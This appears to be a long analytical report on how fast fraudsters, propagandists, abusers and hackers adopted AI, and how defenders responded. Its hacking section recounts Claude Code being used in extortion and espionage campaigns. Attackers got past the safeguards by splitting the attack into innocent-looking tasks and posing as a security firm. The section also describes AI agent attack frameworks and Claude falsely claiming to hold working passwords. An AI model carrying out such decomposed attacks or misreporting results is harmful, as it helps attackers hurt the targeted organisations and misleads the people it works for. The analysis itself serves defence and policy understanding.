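In April 2017 the Canadian start-up Lyrebird demonstrated software that could imitate a voice from a minute of recordings. The first well-known fraud of this kind took place about two years later, in March 2019. According to The Wall Street Journal, a caller who sounded like a chief executive persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000. The victim's insurer blamed voice-cloning software, though the caller might have been a human mimic. Fake video took longer to appear in a large fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what looked like several colleagues.

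Official figures give little sign that such frauds had become routine by 2025. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects victims' reports of online crime, and in 2025 it began labeling those that mention AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. In the table, business email compromise means posing as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. The averages are losses divided by complaints.

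| Crime | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech support fraud | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
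| Employment fraud | $363m | $13m | 3.5% | $14,700 | $18,200 |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |

Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. Distress scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million. These figures may be low partly because the scams already worked without AI. A stranger crying on a bad phone line can pass for a grandchild, so a cloned voice adds less than one might expect.

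The average loss in AI-related complaints is nearly twice the overall average, mostly because so many of them concern investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. For some types of crime, the average loss is higher in AI-related complaints, and for others it is lower.

The label also depends on what victims noticed. Someone who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, so the true share is probably higher. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap would look the same if most of those fraudsters hadn't used AI. Some complaints may also mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI product. The label is new, so the figures can't be compared with earlier years.

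British figures come from banks' records, though they don't separate out AI. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, shows that losses fell in the frauds where a cloned voice seems most useful. Fraud by people posing as a company's chief executive cost £5.6 million in 2025, the least since 2021. Fraud by people posing as the police or a bank cost £55.5 million, the least since 2020. UK Finance credits prevention and customer education. Banks also check whether the name matches the account when someone sets up a transfer, and a convincing voice doesn't change that name.

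City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that investment and romance fraud reached record levels in Britain, rising by 40% and 23%. Both rely on long conversations, which chatbots are good at, so AI may have contributed. But victims can take years to realise that they have lost their money, and many of the cases that banks recorded in 2025 began earlier. Checking the name on the account doesn't prevent these frauds, because the victim means to pay that person. According to the FBI, the gangs behind most cryptocurrency investment fraud are based in Southeast Asia and force trafficked people to run the scams. Replacing workers with a chatbot saves a gang little if it already pays them almost nothing.

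BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, make much stronger claims about AI in a foreword to the British report. BioCatch recorded a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Successful cases in which victims authorised the payment themselves rose by 7%. The two figures come from different sets of institutions and probably count different things. If they covered the same scams, the success rate would have fallen by about a third.

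There is no obvious jump in total losses in either country after ChatGPT. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021, by 49% in 2022 and by between 21% and 33% a year since, although the 2025 increase was the largest in dollars. British losses fell slightly, from £1.31 billion in 2021 to £1.28 billion in 2025, while the number of cases rose from 3.1 million to 4.1 million. Better defences could have offset an effect of AI, since banks have adopted new technology too.

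### Scam messages and the cost of a reply

In March 2023, just after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, Kapoor and Narayanan argued on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute that the risk of malicious use was lower than most people assumed. GPT-J, a somewhat weaker open model, had been available since 2021, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside research. They did know of many people who had misused AI without meaning harm, such as students who cheated on homework and people who flooded a science fiction magazine with machine-written stories. Criminals have more reason to hide what they do, but the first visible misuse of text models came from people trying to save time or make a little money.

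Their explanation was that writing is a small part of the work of spamming, and that the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it. They cited an argument that spammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and spammers waste less time on the rest.

Suppose a million crude messages bring 100 replies, 10 of which lead to a payment of $2,000, while a million polished messages bring 2,000 replies, 20 of which lead to the same payment. If each reply takes $50 of someone's time to answer, the crude messages earn $15,000 and the polished ones lose $60,000. A spammer with a free, perfect writing tool would still send the crude version. But if a chatbot can handle each reply for $1, the crude messages earn $19,900 and the polished ones $38,000.

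So the argument holds only while people have to answer the replies. Kapoor and Narayanan partly anticipated this when they wrote that personalised conversation was probably a bigger threat than cheap messages. By 2025 the FBI was describing investment fraudsters who often used AI to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently. Between those dates AI became a routine tool for at least some of these groups, but complaints don't show in which year. Their use of AI for translation is even harder to date, because free translation software was already good enough for many scams.

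### What happened to the wave of disinformation?

Kapoor and Narayanan argued similarly that the cost of producing disinformation doesn't limit influence campaigns. They also said that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed absent for a few more months after the leak.

Reports of AI use in fraud did appear. Sellers were advertising criminal chatbots by that summer, though most were poor, and thousands of victims now mention AI in their complaints. The forecast looks more accurate as a claim about damage, since total fraud losses haven't clearly departed from their earlier trend.

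Disinformation is harder to assess, because people who believe a false story don't file complaints. One closely studied case is DCWeekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site began using OpenAI's models in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the experiment can't show how many people the site reached or convinced.

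Propaganda has become easier to produce since then. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes a mainstream chatbot that also produced Nazi and Islamic State imagery. The forecast about whether easily made propaganda finds a larger audience is still neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Half the uploads, few of the listeners

Data on music streaming are better, because platforms record both uploads and plays. A streaming fraudster uploads AI-generated tracks, has automated accounts play them, and collects a share of the royalties. A million fraudulent plays are harder to spot when they are spread across 10,000 songs than when they all go to one unknown song.

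The French service Deezer received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 by November, or 34% of all uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. These tracks first exceeded half of daily uploads in July 2026, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

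In the imitation equation, the rise from 34% to half in eight months gives a b of about 1 a year, twice the rate for American businesses. But these percentages are shares of tracks, while the business surveys count firms. One person can upload thousands of songs, so a few heavy users could produce the same curve.

All this AI music attracts very little listening. Wendel puts it at 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% is right, genuine listening to AI music made up less than half a percent of all streams. That share is a weak measure of how people respond to a new AI track compared with a new human one, because total streams include decades of older music.

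The same figures suggest that AI hasn't taken over streaming fraud either. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up at most 2.6% of all streams (85% of 3%), so at least two thirds of the fraud used other music. Fraudsters have probably always had more trouble getting fake listeners that the platform can't recognise than getting songs, and a song generator doesn't supply those listeners.

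Deezer has also adapted. It pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent, and between January 2025 and August 2026 it removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months. A single platform can make such changes for all its users at once. All these figures come from Deezer's own detector, which misses an unknown number of AI tracks. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, so it has a reason to stress both the problem and its success.

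### When more output stops paying

Cheap output lowers the return on each message even if nobody improves their defences. Suppose each message has a chance p of fooling a susceptible person, and that people can be fooled only once, because they learn from it or run out of money. After m messages, the share who have fallen for one is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p at 1%, a hundred messages catch 63% of these people and two hundred catch 87%. Doubling the messages adds only 37% to the number of victims, so the return per message falls by nearly a third. This effect is much smaller when people receive few messages, and going from one message to two almost doubles the number of victims. Saturation should therefore protect people best against scams that are already common, and least against new kinds of scam or scams in languages that scammers had neglected.

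In practice p falls too, as filters improve and people become warier. British card fraud shows that successful attacks can rise sharply without raising total losses. UK Finance recorded 1.4 million cases of fraudulent remote purchases in 2016 and 3.2 million in 2025, but total losses fell slightly, from £432 million to £424 million. Banks had started to require one-time passcodes for many payments. Criminals still trick people into revealing the codes, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. The data don't link the extra cases to AI.

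More people still have to cancel cards and dispute payments. The argument also holds only if the attacker wants money. A man who makes a fake nude of a woman he knows loses nothing when many others do the same, and she is harmed just as much.

### Abusive images

The lag to first use was shortest for sexual images. In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes", after whom the technique is now named, was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Abusive users were among the first to find a popular use for the technique. By its peak in 2023, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 such videos of 3,800 people, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

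Images of child sexual abuse followed almost as quickly. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, appeared in August 2022. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on one dark web forum.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before. Videos rose much faster, from 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), to 3,443, an increase of 26,385% that the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) repeats. Still images must therefore have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The most likely explanation is that some offenders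 switched to video when it became possible to make it well. Good open-weight video generators appeared only around the end of 2024, so the switch took a year at most.

The AI-generated material is also more extreme, and users can ask a generator for more severe content. In *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026), 65% of the AI videos fall into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos.

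These counts cover only what analysts found, not what offenders make and keep on their own computers. Some creators also produce large sets of images of the same child, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, so a few people may account for much of the total. AI material was still a small part of what the charity saw. The charity's *Annual Report 2025* records 317,101 new images and videos of all kinds added to its list of known material.

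### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users could post a photograph there, ask for changes and have Grok publish the result. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

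The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were three million sexualised images. It judged 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its definition included images of men, children and people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 (19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling error). None of these figures is a count of victims or of illegal images. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, and a bikini picture is less explicit than most of what Mr. Deepfakes carried.

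Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, so the episode is a rare chance to see what happens when frictions fall and the capability stays much the same. Grok was easy to use and built into a network that people already had open, but that was also true before 31 December, when it was posting about 35,000 images a day. The main change that day was publicity. Musk's post made a huge audience aware of the tool and made it look like a joke. Because requests and results were public, users could then see what worked and copy it, which criminals on forums usually can't do.

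Most users of Mr. Deepfakes had gone looking for it, but on X, many people who would never have searched for such a tool tried one when they came across it. In the harm equation, removing the friction raised both N, the number of people willing to make these images, and the share of them who had adopted the tool.

Restoring some friction had a quick effect. On 8 January X restricted image requests to paying users, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. A subscription is cheap, but most people wouldn't pay for one to make a joke, and it leaves a payment record. A week later X stopped Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Users could still make sexual images privately on Grok's separate app and website, so some of the decline may only reflect people moving there.

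Enforcement has been much slower. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Reuters had meanwhile found that Grok would still make sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

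## Hacking: how fast attackers adopt and how fast defenders patch

A hacker trying to break into a hospital is in a race with its IT staff. The hacker needs a tool that exploits a weakness, and the staff need to remove the weakness, usually by installing a patch from the software maker. The damage depends on how long the hacker has the tool before the hospital fixes the weakness. The hospital faces the same kinds of frictions that slow commercial adoption, such as old equipment that a patch might break and managers who have to approve the downtime.

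### Fifty-nine days in 2017

One well-documented race between attackers and defenders took place before AI could help either side. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue, a program that took advantage of a software flaw and worked on most versions of Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it a month after Microsoft released a patch.

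| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 2 May at the latest | Criminals use it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers | 49 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry ransomware spreads worldwide | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

The attackers got a finished exploit for free, so they had little to learn or build. They first used it within 18 days of the leak. Large-scale harm began 28 days after the leak with WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

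The patch was also free, and defenders had it a month earlier. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the body responsible for health service technology in England, told hospitals to install it. WannaCry still disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts. Britain's National Audit Office later found that every infected health organisation had Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Some of the old systems were inside medical equipment such as scanners, which hospitals couldn't update without the supplier.

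The attackers behind WannaCry collected only about $140,000, or less than a dollar per infected computer, partly because the program had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. Trouble collecting ransoms cost them most of their potential income, but it didn't protect the hospitals that WannaCry infected.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya stole passwords, which let it move from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. A company that had patched 99% of its 500 computers would still have had five that NotPetya could enter through.

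### How long a flaw stays open

Time-to-exploit runs from when a flaw or its patch is published to the first known attack. Time-to-patch runs from the patch's release until a stated share of systems have it. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* put time-to-exploit at "days" and predicted that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

Figures on how fast attackers exploit flaws and how fast defenders patch them mostly come from companies that sell security. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, among flaws the US government lists as known to be exploited, mass exploitation began after a median of five days, while organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. Attackers had therefore become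 this fast before AI models could do much hacking.

If half of the remaining systems get the patch every h days, the share still exposed when attacks begin after t days is

2^(−t/h)

| Time to patch half of systems | Attacks begin after 30 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 69% exposed | 94% | 99% |
| 14 days | 23% | 78% | 95% |
| 2 days | Under 0.1% | 18% | 71% |

At the 55-day patching pace, attackers who speed up from five days to one find only five percentage points more systems exposed. They would gain much more by attacking more organisations, because almost all are still exposed. Defenders gain a lot from patching within days but little from patching slightly faster. Real patching is less regular than in the formula, because some organisations install urgent fixes overnight and some old machines never get them.

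Organisations have coped with slow patching partly because attackers ignore most flaws. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that firms can fix only 5% to 20% of their known flaws each month, but that attackers ever use only 2% to 5% of published ones. If a company has 1,000 known flaws, can fix 100 a month, and correctly predicts the 30 that attackers will use, it can fix all 30 in the first month. If AI makes exploits so easy to produce that attackers use 200, the company will still have half of them open after a month, even if it predicts them perfectly.

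### The record up to summer 2026

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. The groups had mostly asked for help with research, translation and simple code, and OpenAI thought the models had added little to the groups' existing abilities. The report came 14 months after ChatGPT's release, though the groups may have started using the models much earlier.

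A month before, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* had forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The number of nationally significant incidents the agency handled rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the following year, but this is poor evidence for the forecast because the figures don't show how many attackers used AI.

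Anthropic published two more detailed accounts in 2025. In the first, in August, it reported that one hacker had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent helped the hacker get into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Anthropic had released a preview of Claude Code in February and disrupted the hacker's operation in July, so criminal use began within about five months of release.

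In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a legitimate security company.

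Many security researchers were sceptical. Some complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, which other defenders could have used to check its account. Others noted that the attackers relied on widely available hacking tools and that few of the attacks had worked. Some doubted that criminals could get such reliable work from a model that often failed honest users. Anthropic itself acknowledged that Claude had claimed to have passwords that didn't work and had presented public information as secret.

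These objections cast more doubt on the 80% to 90% figure than on the claim that the campaign took place. The figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent may make thousands of trivial requests while a person makes the few decisions that matter. But the sceptics' point about ordinary tools isn't evidence against rapid adoption, because if AI can run existing tools, attackers don't have to wait for it to invent better ones.

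In May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and expected that skilled people would still be needed. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. The November case fits that forecast, because people still approved the important steps. The agency also expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while other groups would adapt commercial and open models.

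On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning gives no data to support this timeline. It advises business leaders to patch faster, replace unsupported systems and restrict access, and the agencies acknowledge that none of this advice is new.

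### Autumn 2026

For several months, the warning seemed to have come true only for software makers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that companies had issued patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November, as the NCSC launched its annual review, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery.

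Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The two November statements seem to conflict because they cover different things. The first compared the exploitation of flaws with the large number that software makers were finding. The second was about attacks that used AI, and attackers can use AI to find a forgotten password as well as a new flaw. Timing may also matter, because the annual review, which includes the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), covers the year to 31 August, ending just before the rise began. Victims also take time to notice a break-in, and investigators take longer to work out what tools the attacker used.

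The NCSC attributed the rise largely to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan an attack, run existing hacking tools and try again when something fails. Developers built them for red teaming, in which an organisation pays people to attack it and report what they find. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illicit resellers.

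Artex received the most attention of these frameworks. Its developers released it as open-source software in July 2026, and the FBI traced malicious use back to at least August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). In October, attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used it.

In the adoption inequality, a framework reduces L and I because somebody else has already connected the model to the tools. The attacker still has to install it, obtain a model and choose a victim. The NCSC said these frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. But it said the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools they ran gave attackers no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

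Exhaustive searching can make an attacker much more successful without any new technique. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and services reachable from the internet, and one of them is unprotected. A person with time to check 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it, while an AI agent that checks them all will find it. The weakness may have gone unexploited for years because nobody was willing to do such boring work.

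The frameworks also send so many requests that defenders can easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that later versions may be harder to detect. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), some traffic from Artex contains the word "artex". Attackers who leave the name in probably haven't learned much about the tool. But investigators catch careless users most easily, so the FBI may have missed the more careful ones.

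### How large was the rise?

Nobody has published a count of AI-assisted attacks for the whole period. The NCSC gave no figures with its statement. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, but it did not name victims or say how many incidents there were. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

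The spread of Artex is easier to track. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after 8 October, by which time the code-hosting site GitHub no longer carried the tool. Withdrawing the original therefore did little to stop copies spreading.

The total grew about tenfold in the 47 days after the withdrawal, doubling every two weeks. That would give a b of about 18 a year in the imitation equation, compared with 0.5 for AI use among American businesses. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the count covers one new product, and single products can spread much faster than a whole technology. One person can also run many panels, and some of the users were researchers or legitimate security testers. The withdrawal may also have attracted attention to the tool.

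### From capability to routine use

How long attackers lagged depends mostly on the starting date. In this table, the lag to routine use ends in September 2026, when the rise reported by the NCSC began. This uses "routine" loosely, because the agency described incidents across multiple sectors but didn't estimate what share of attackers used AI.

| Starting point | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|
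| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Routine use | 46 months |
| First preview of Claude Code, February 2025 | First documented extortion campaign, July 2025 | 5 months |
| That campaign | Routine use | 14 months |
| Mythos Preview completes AISI's simulated company attack, April 2026 | Routine use | 5 months |
| Open release of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Routine use | 3 months |
| Release of Artex, July 2026 | First malicious use, August 2026 | Weeks |

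ChatGPT's release is a poor starting point for measuring the lag from a proven capability to routine use, because the models of 2022 couldn't carry out a break-in. April 2026 is too late, because agents had already done much of the work in real attacks the year before. That date also refers to a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The best estimate of the lag is therefore about 14 months. For most of that time, attackers had no widely used framework that combined the necessary tools with a cheap, capable model. Once one was available, they adopted it within weeks or months.

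In early October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of American businesses reported using AI, mostly for a few tasks. Only 11% of the largest American companies had integrated it deeply into their processes in 2025. Attackers went from first trials to serious operations faster than most large companies do. But the evidence doesn't show that a larger share of attackers than of businesses had adopted AI, because nobody knows how many attackers there are. Software companies were just as quick as attackers, taking up coding agents within months of the tools becoming good enough.

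State hackers tried AI early but may take longer to use it routinely. In its annual review, the NCSC forecast that China and Russia would "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. This suggests that the agency didn't yet consider such use routine, even though state-linked groups had been trying AI models for more than two years.

Those groups also needed it less. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that NCSC head Richard Horne linked 200 attacks on British critical infrastructure in the first five months of the year to hostile states. That is 40 a month, before the autumn rise. According to the NCSC, even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had patches. A state with skilled staff and plenty of unpatched targets gains less from each use of AI than a criminal who lacks both skilled staff and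 time.

Attackers also don't yet appear to routinely use the best hacking abilities AISI has measured. Two OpenAI models solved its Zero Energy range, but with their safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of defenders matters a great deal if real AI attacks are as noisy as the NCSC describes. In the attacks the FBI has studied, people still choose the targets and supervise the agents, so the NCSC's 2025 forecast about full automation has held up so far.

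### Why the forums looked quiet in July

The studies of criminal forums found little disruption from AI up to July 2026, only two months before the rise that the NCSC reported. Timing partly explains the difference, because the latest forum data end on 10 July and Artex appeared that month.

The forum studies also help explain why adoption was then so fast. Beginners had struggled with AI because they couldn't repair the code it wrote or decide what to ask for next. A framework supplies tested tools and makes many of those decisions for them. Artex's developers made it for security testing, which also fits Hughes and colleagues' view that criminals are good at adapting products from legitimate industry.

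The two sources also cover different people. A state hacker or a small extortion group has little reason to discuss its methods on a public forum, while incident investigators see whoever gets into a network. The two Anthropic cases from 2025 show that such attackers could use AI successfully while most forum members were still complaining about it.

Even so, the autumn reports don't prove that the forum researchers were wrong about disruption. The NCSC counted a rise in attacks that used AI, but the same people might have carried out some of those attacks without it. Nobody has yet shown a matching rise in ransoms or in criminals' incomes, and criminals still have to find buyers for stolen databases. More break-ins can also do serious damage without making the attackers richer, as WannaCry did.

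### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made one part of defence, fixing software flaws, much faster. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in one month. The British government has also used AI to examine its own networks. It planned Project DROMOS as a four-week trial, then extended it to live systems and found hundreds of possible security problems there, some of them critical.

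In their 2026 Knight Institute essay replying to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from an earlier case that such tools can end up favouring defenders. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, and symbolic execution engines work through the paths a program could take. Both have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but software makers used them to find and fix flaws first. The makers had better access to the programs they were testing, and the security industry paid for much of the work.

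They don't claim the change was painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines when malicious programs first spread across the internet. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

The fuzzing precedent is good evidence about finding flaws but much weaker evidence about what happens next, because a fuzzer doesn't install patches. A software maker that finds a flaw can usually fix its own code, but thousands of other organisations then have to install the fix. The attacks that the NCSC described in November mostly succeeded because organisations had left known weaknesses in place. A fuzzer also tends to produce a crash, which an expert has to turn into a working attack, whereas current AI agents can do much of that work.

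Faster discovery of flaws can make things worse for organisations that patch slowly, because attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was and exploit it in systems that haven't been updated. If a small IT team can test and install 50 updates a month and its suppliers release 100, the backlog grows by 50 every month. Some of the extra patches will be unimportant, but the team has to spend time working out which.

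David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked, but a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made the network safer. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Martin reports that somebody therefore has to approve each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

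Suppose a company could let an AI agent install 50 patches a year without human approval. Each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage that costs £500,000, so the expected cost is £25,000 a year. If faster patching reduces the annual chance of a £1 million break-in by two percentage points, it saves an expected £20,000, which is too little to justify using the agent. If attacks become more frequent and the reduction grows to six points, the expected saving rises to £60,000, and the company should use it. Attackers' adoption of AI gives defenders a reason to adopt it too, but usually only after attacks have become more common.

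The fear of outages is realistic. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Chismon suggests judging each kind of automated action by how many systems it affects, how critical they are, how predictable the result is and how easily someone can reverse it. An organisation could begin by letting AI summarise reports of new threats, a task that can't take a network down.

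The NCSC's annual review is more optimistic and predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own their networks, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. This prediction is compatible with Chismon's argument, because the review makes the advantage depend on investment and "disciplined adoption", and Chismon was describing what defenders can do now.

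Britain is trying to spare individual organisations some of that work. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for weaknesses across the country's infrastructure and economy. Neither project can quickly replace unsupported computers in places such as hospitals.

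On 1 December, after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC called them a "significant step up" in capability. The NCSC told every organisation to reassess its risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it wants IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. If organisations still take 55 days to fix half of their most dangerous flaws, they would have to patch more than a hundred times faster to meet that target. Disconnecting systems that don't need to be online is more realistic for many of them, because it only has to be done once and protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

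## Armed groups and states: dynamite, suicide bombing, drones and cyber forces

Hackers could adopt Artex within weeks because its developers had already done most of the difficult work. Armed groups and armies have often had to change how they recruit, train and fight before a new weapon was useful to them. Researchers can trace the use of some of these weapons over decades and see who adopted them late and who never did.

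### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), examines what a military innovation requires of its adopters, which may include money and organisational change, such as new ways of recruiting, training and commanding. Adoption capacity is the money and organisational flexibility that a state or group needs to adopt the innovation. In the adoption inequality, the money is P and the organisational change is mostly I.

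*The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of Horowitz's book of the same name, reports that expensive innovations can favour rich countries, but that they often struggle with organisationally complicated ones.

Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an armed group to adopt. Horowitz cites a figure of $150 for the bomb. The group also has to find people willing to kill themselves, replace them afterwards, and drop much of its usual training, which teaches members to avoid capture and resist interrogation. Commanders who made their names with hijackings or remote-controlled bombs may resist a tactic that makes their skills less important.

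Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still needed training. In the mid-1990s Osama bin Laden sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group behind the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Al-Qaeda used what they learned to bomb two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

Horowitz tested the theory on a database of 823 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006. He dropped groups that had attacked only once or never killed anyone, which left 233, of which 41 had carried out suicide attacks. He then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to relate adoption of suicide attacks to a group's age, motives, region and links to al-Qaeda. He measured age as the years between a group's founding and 2006.

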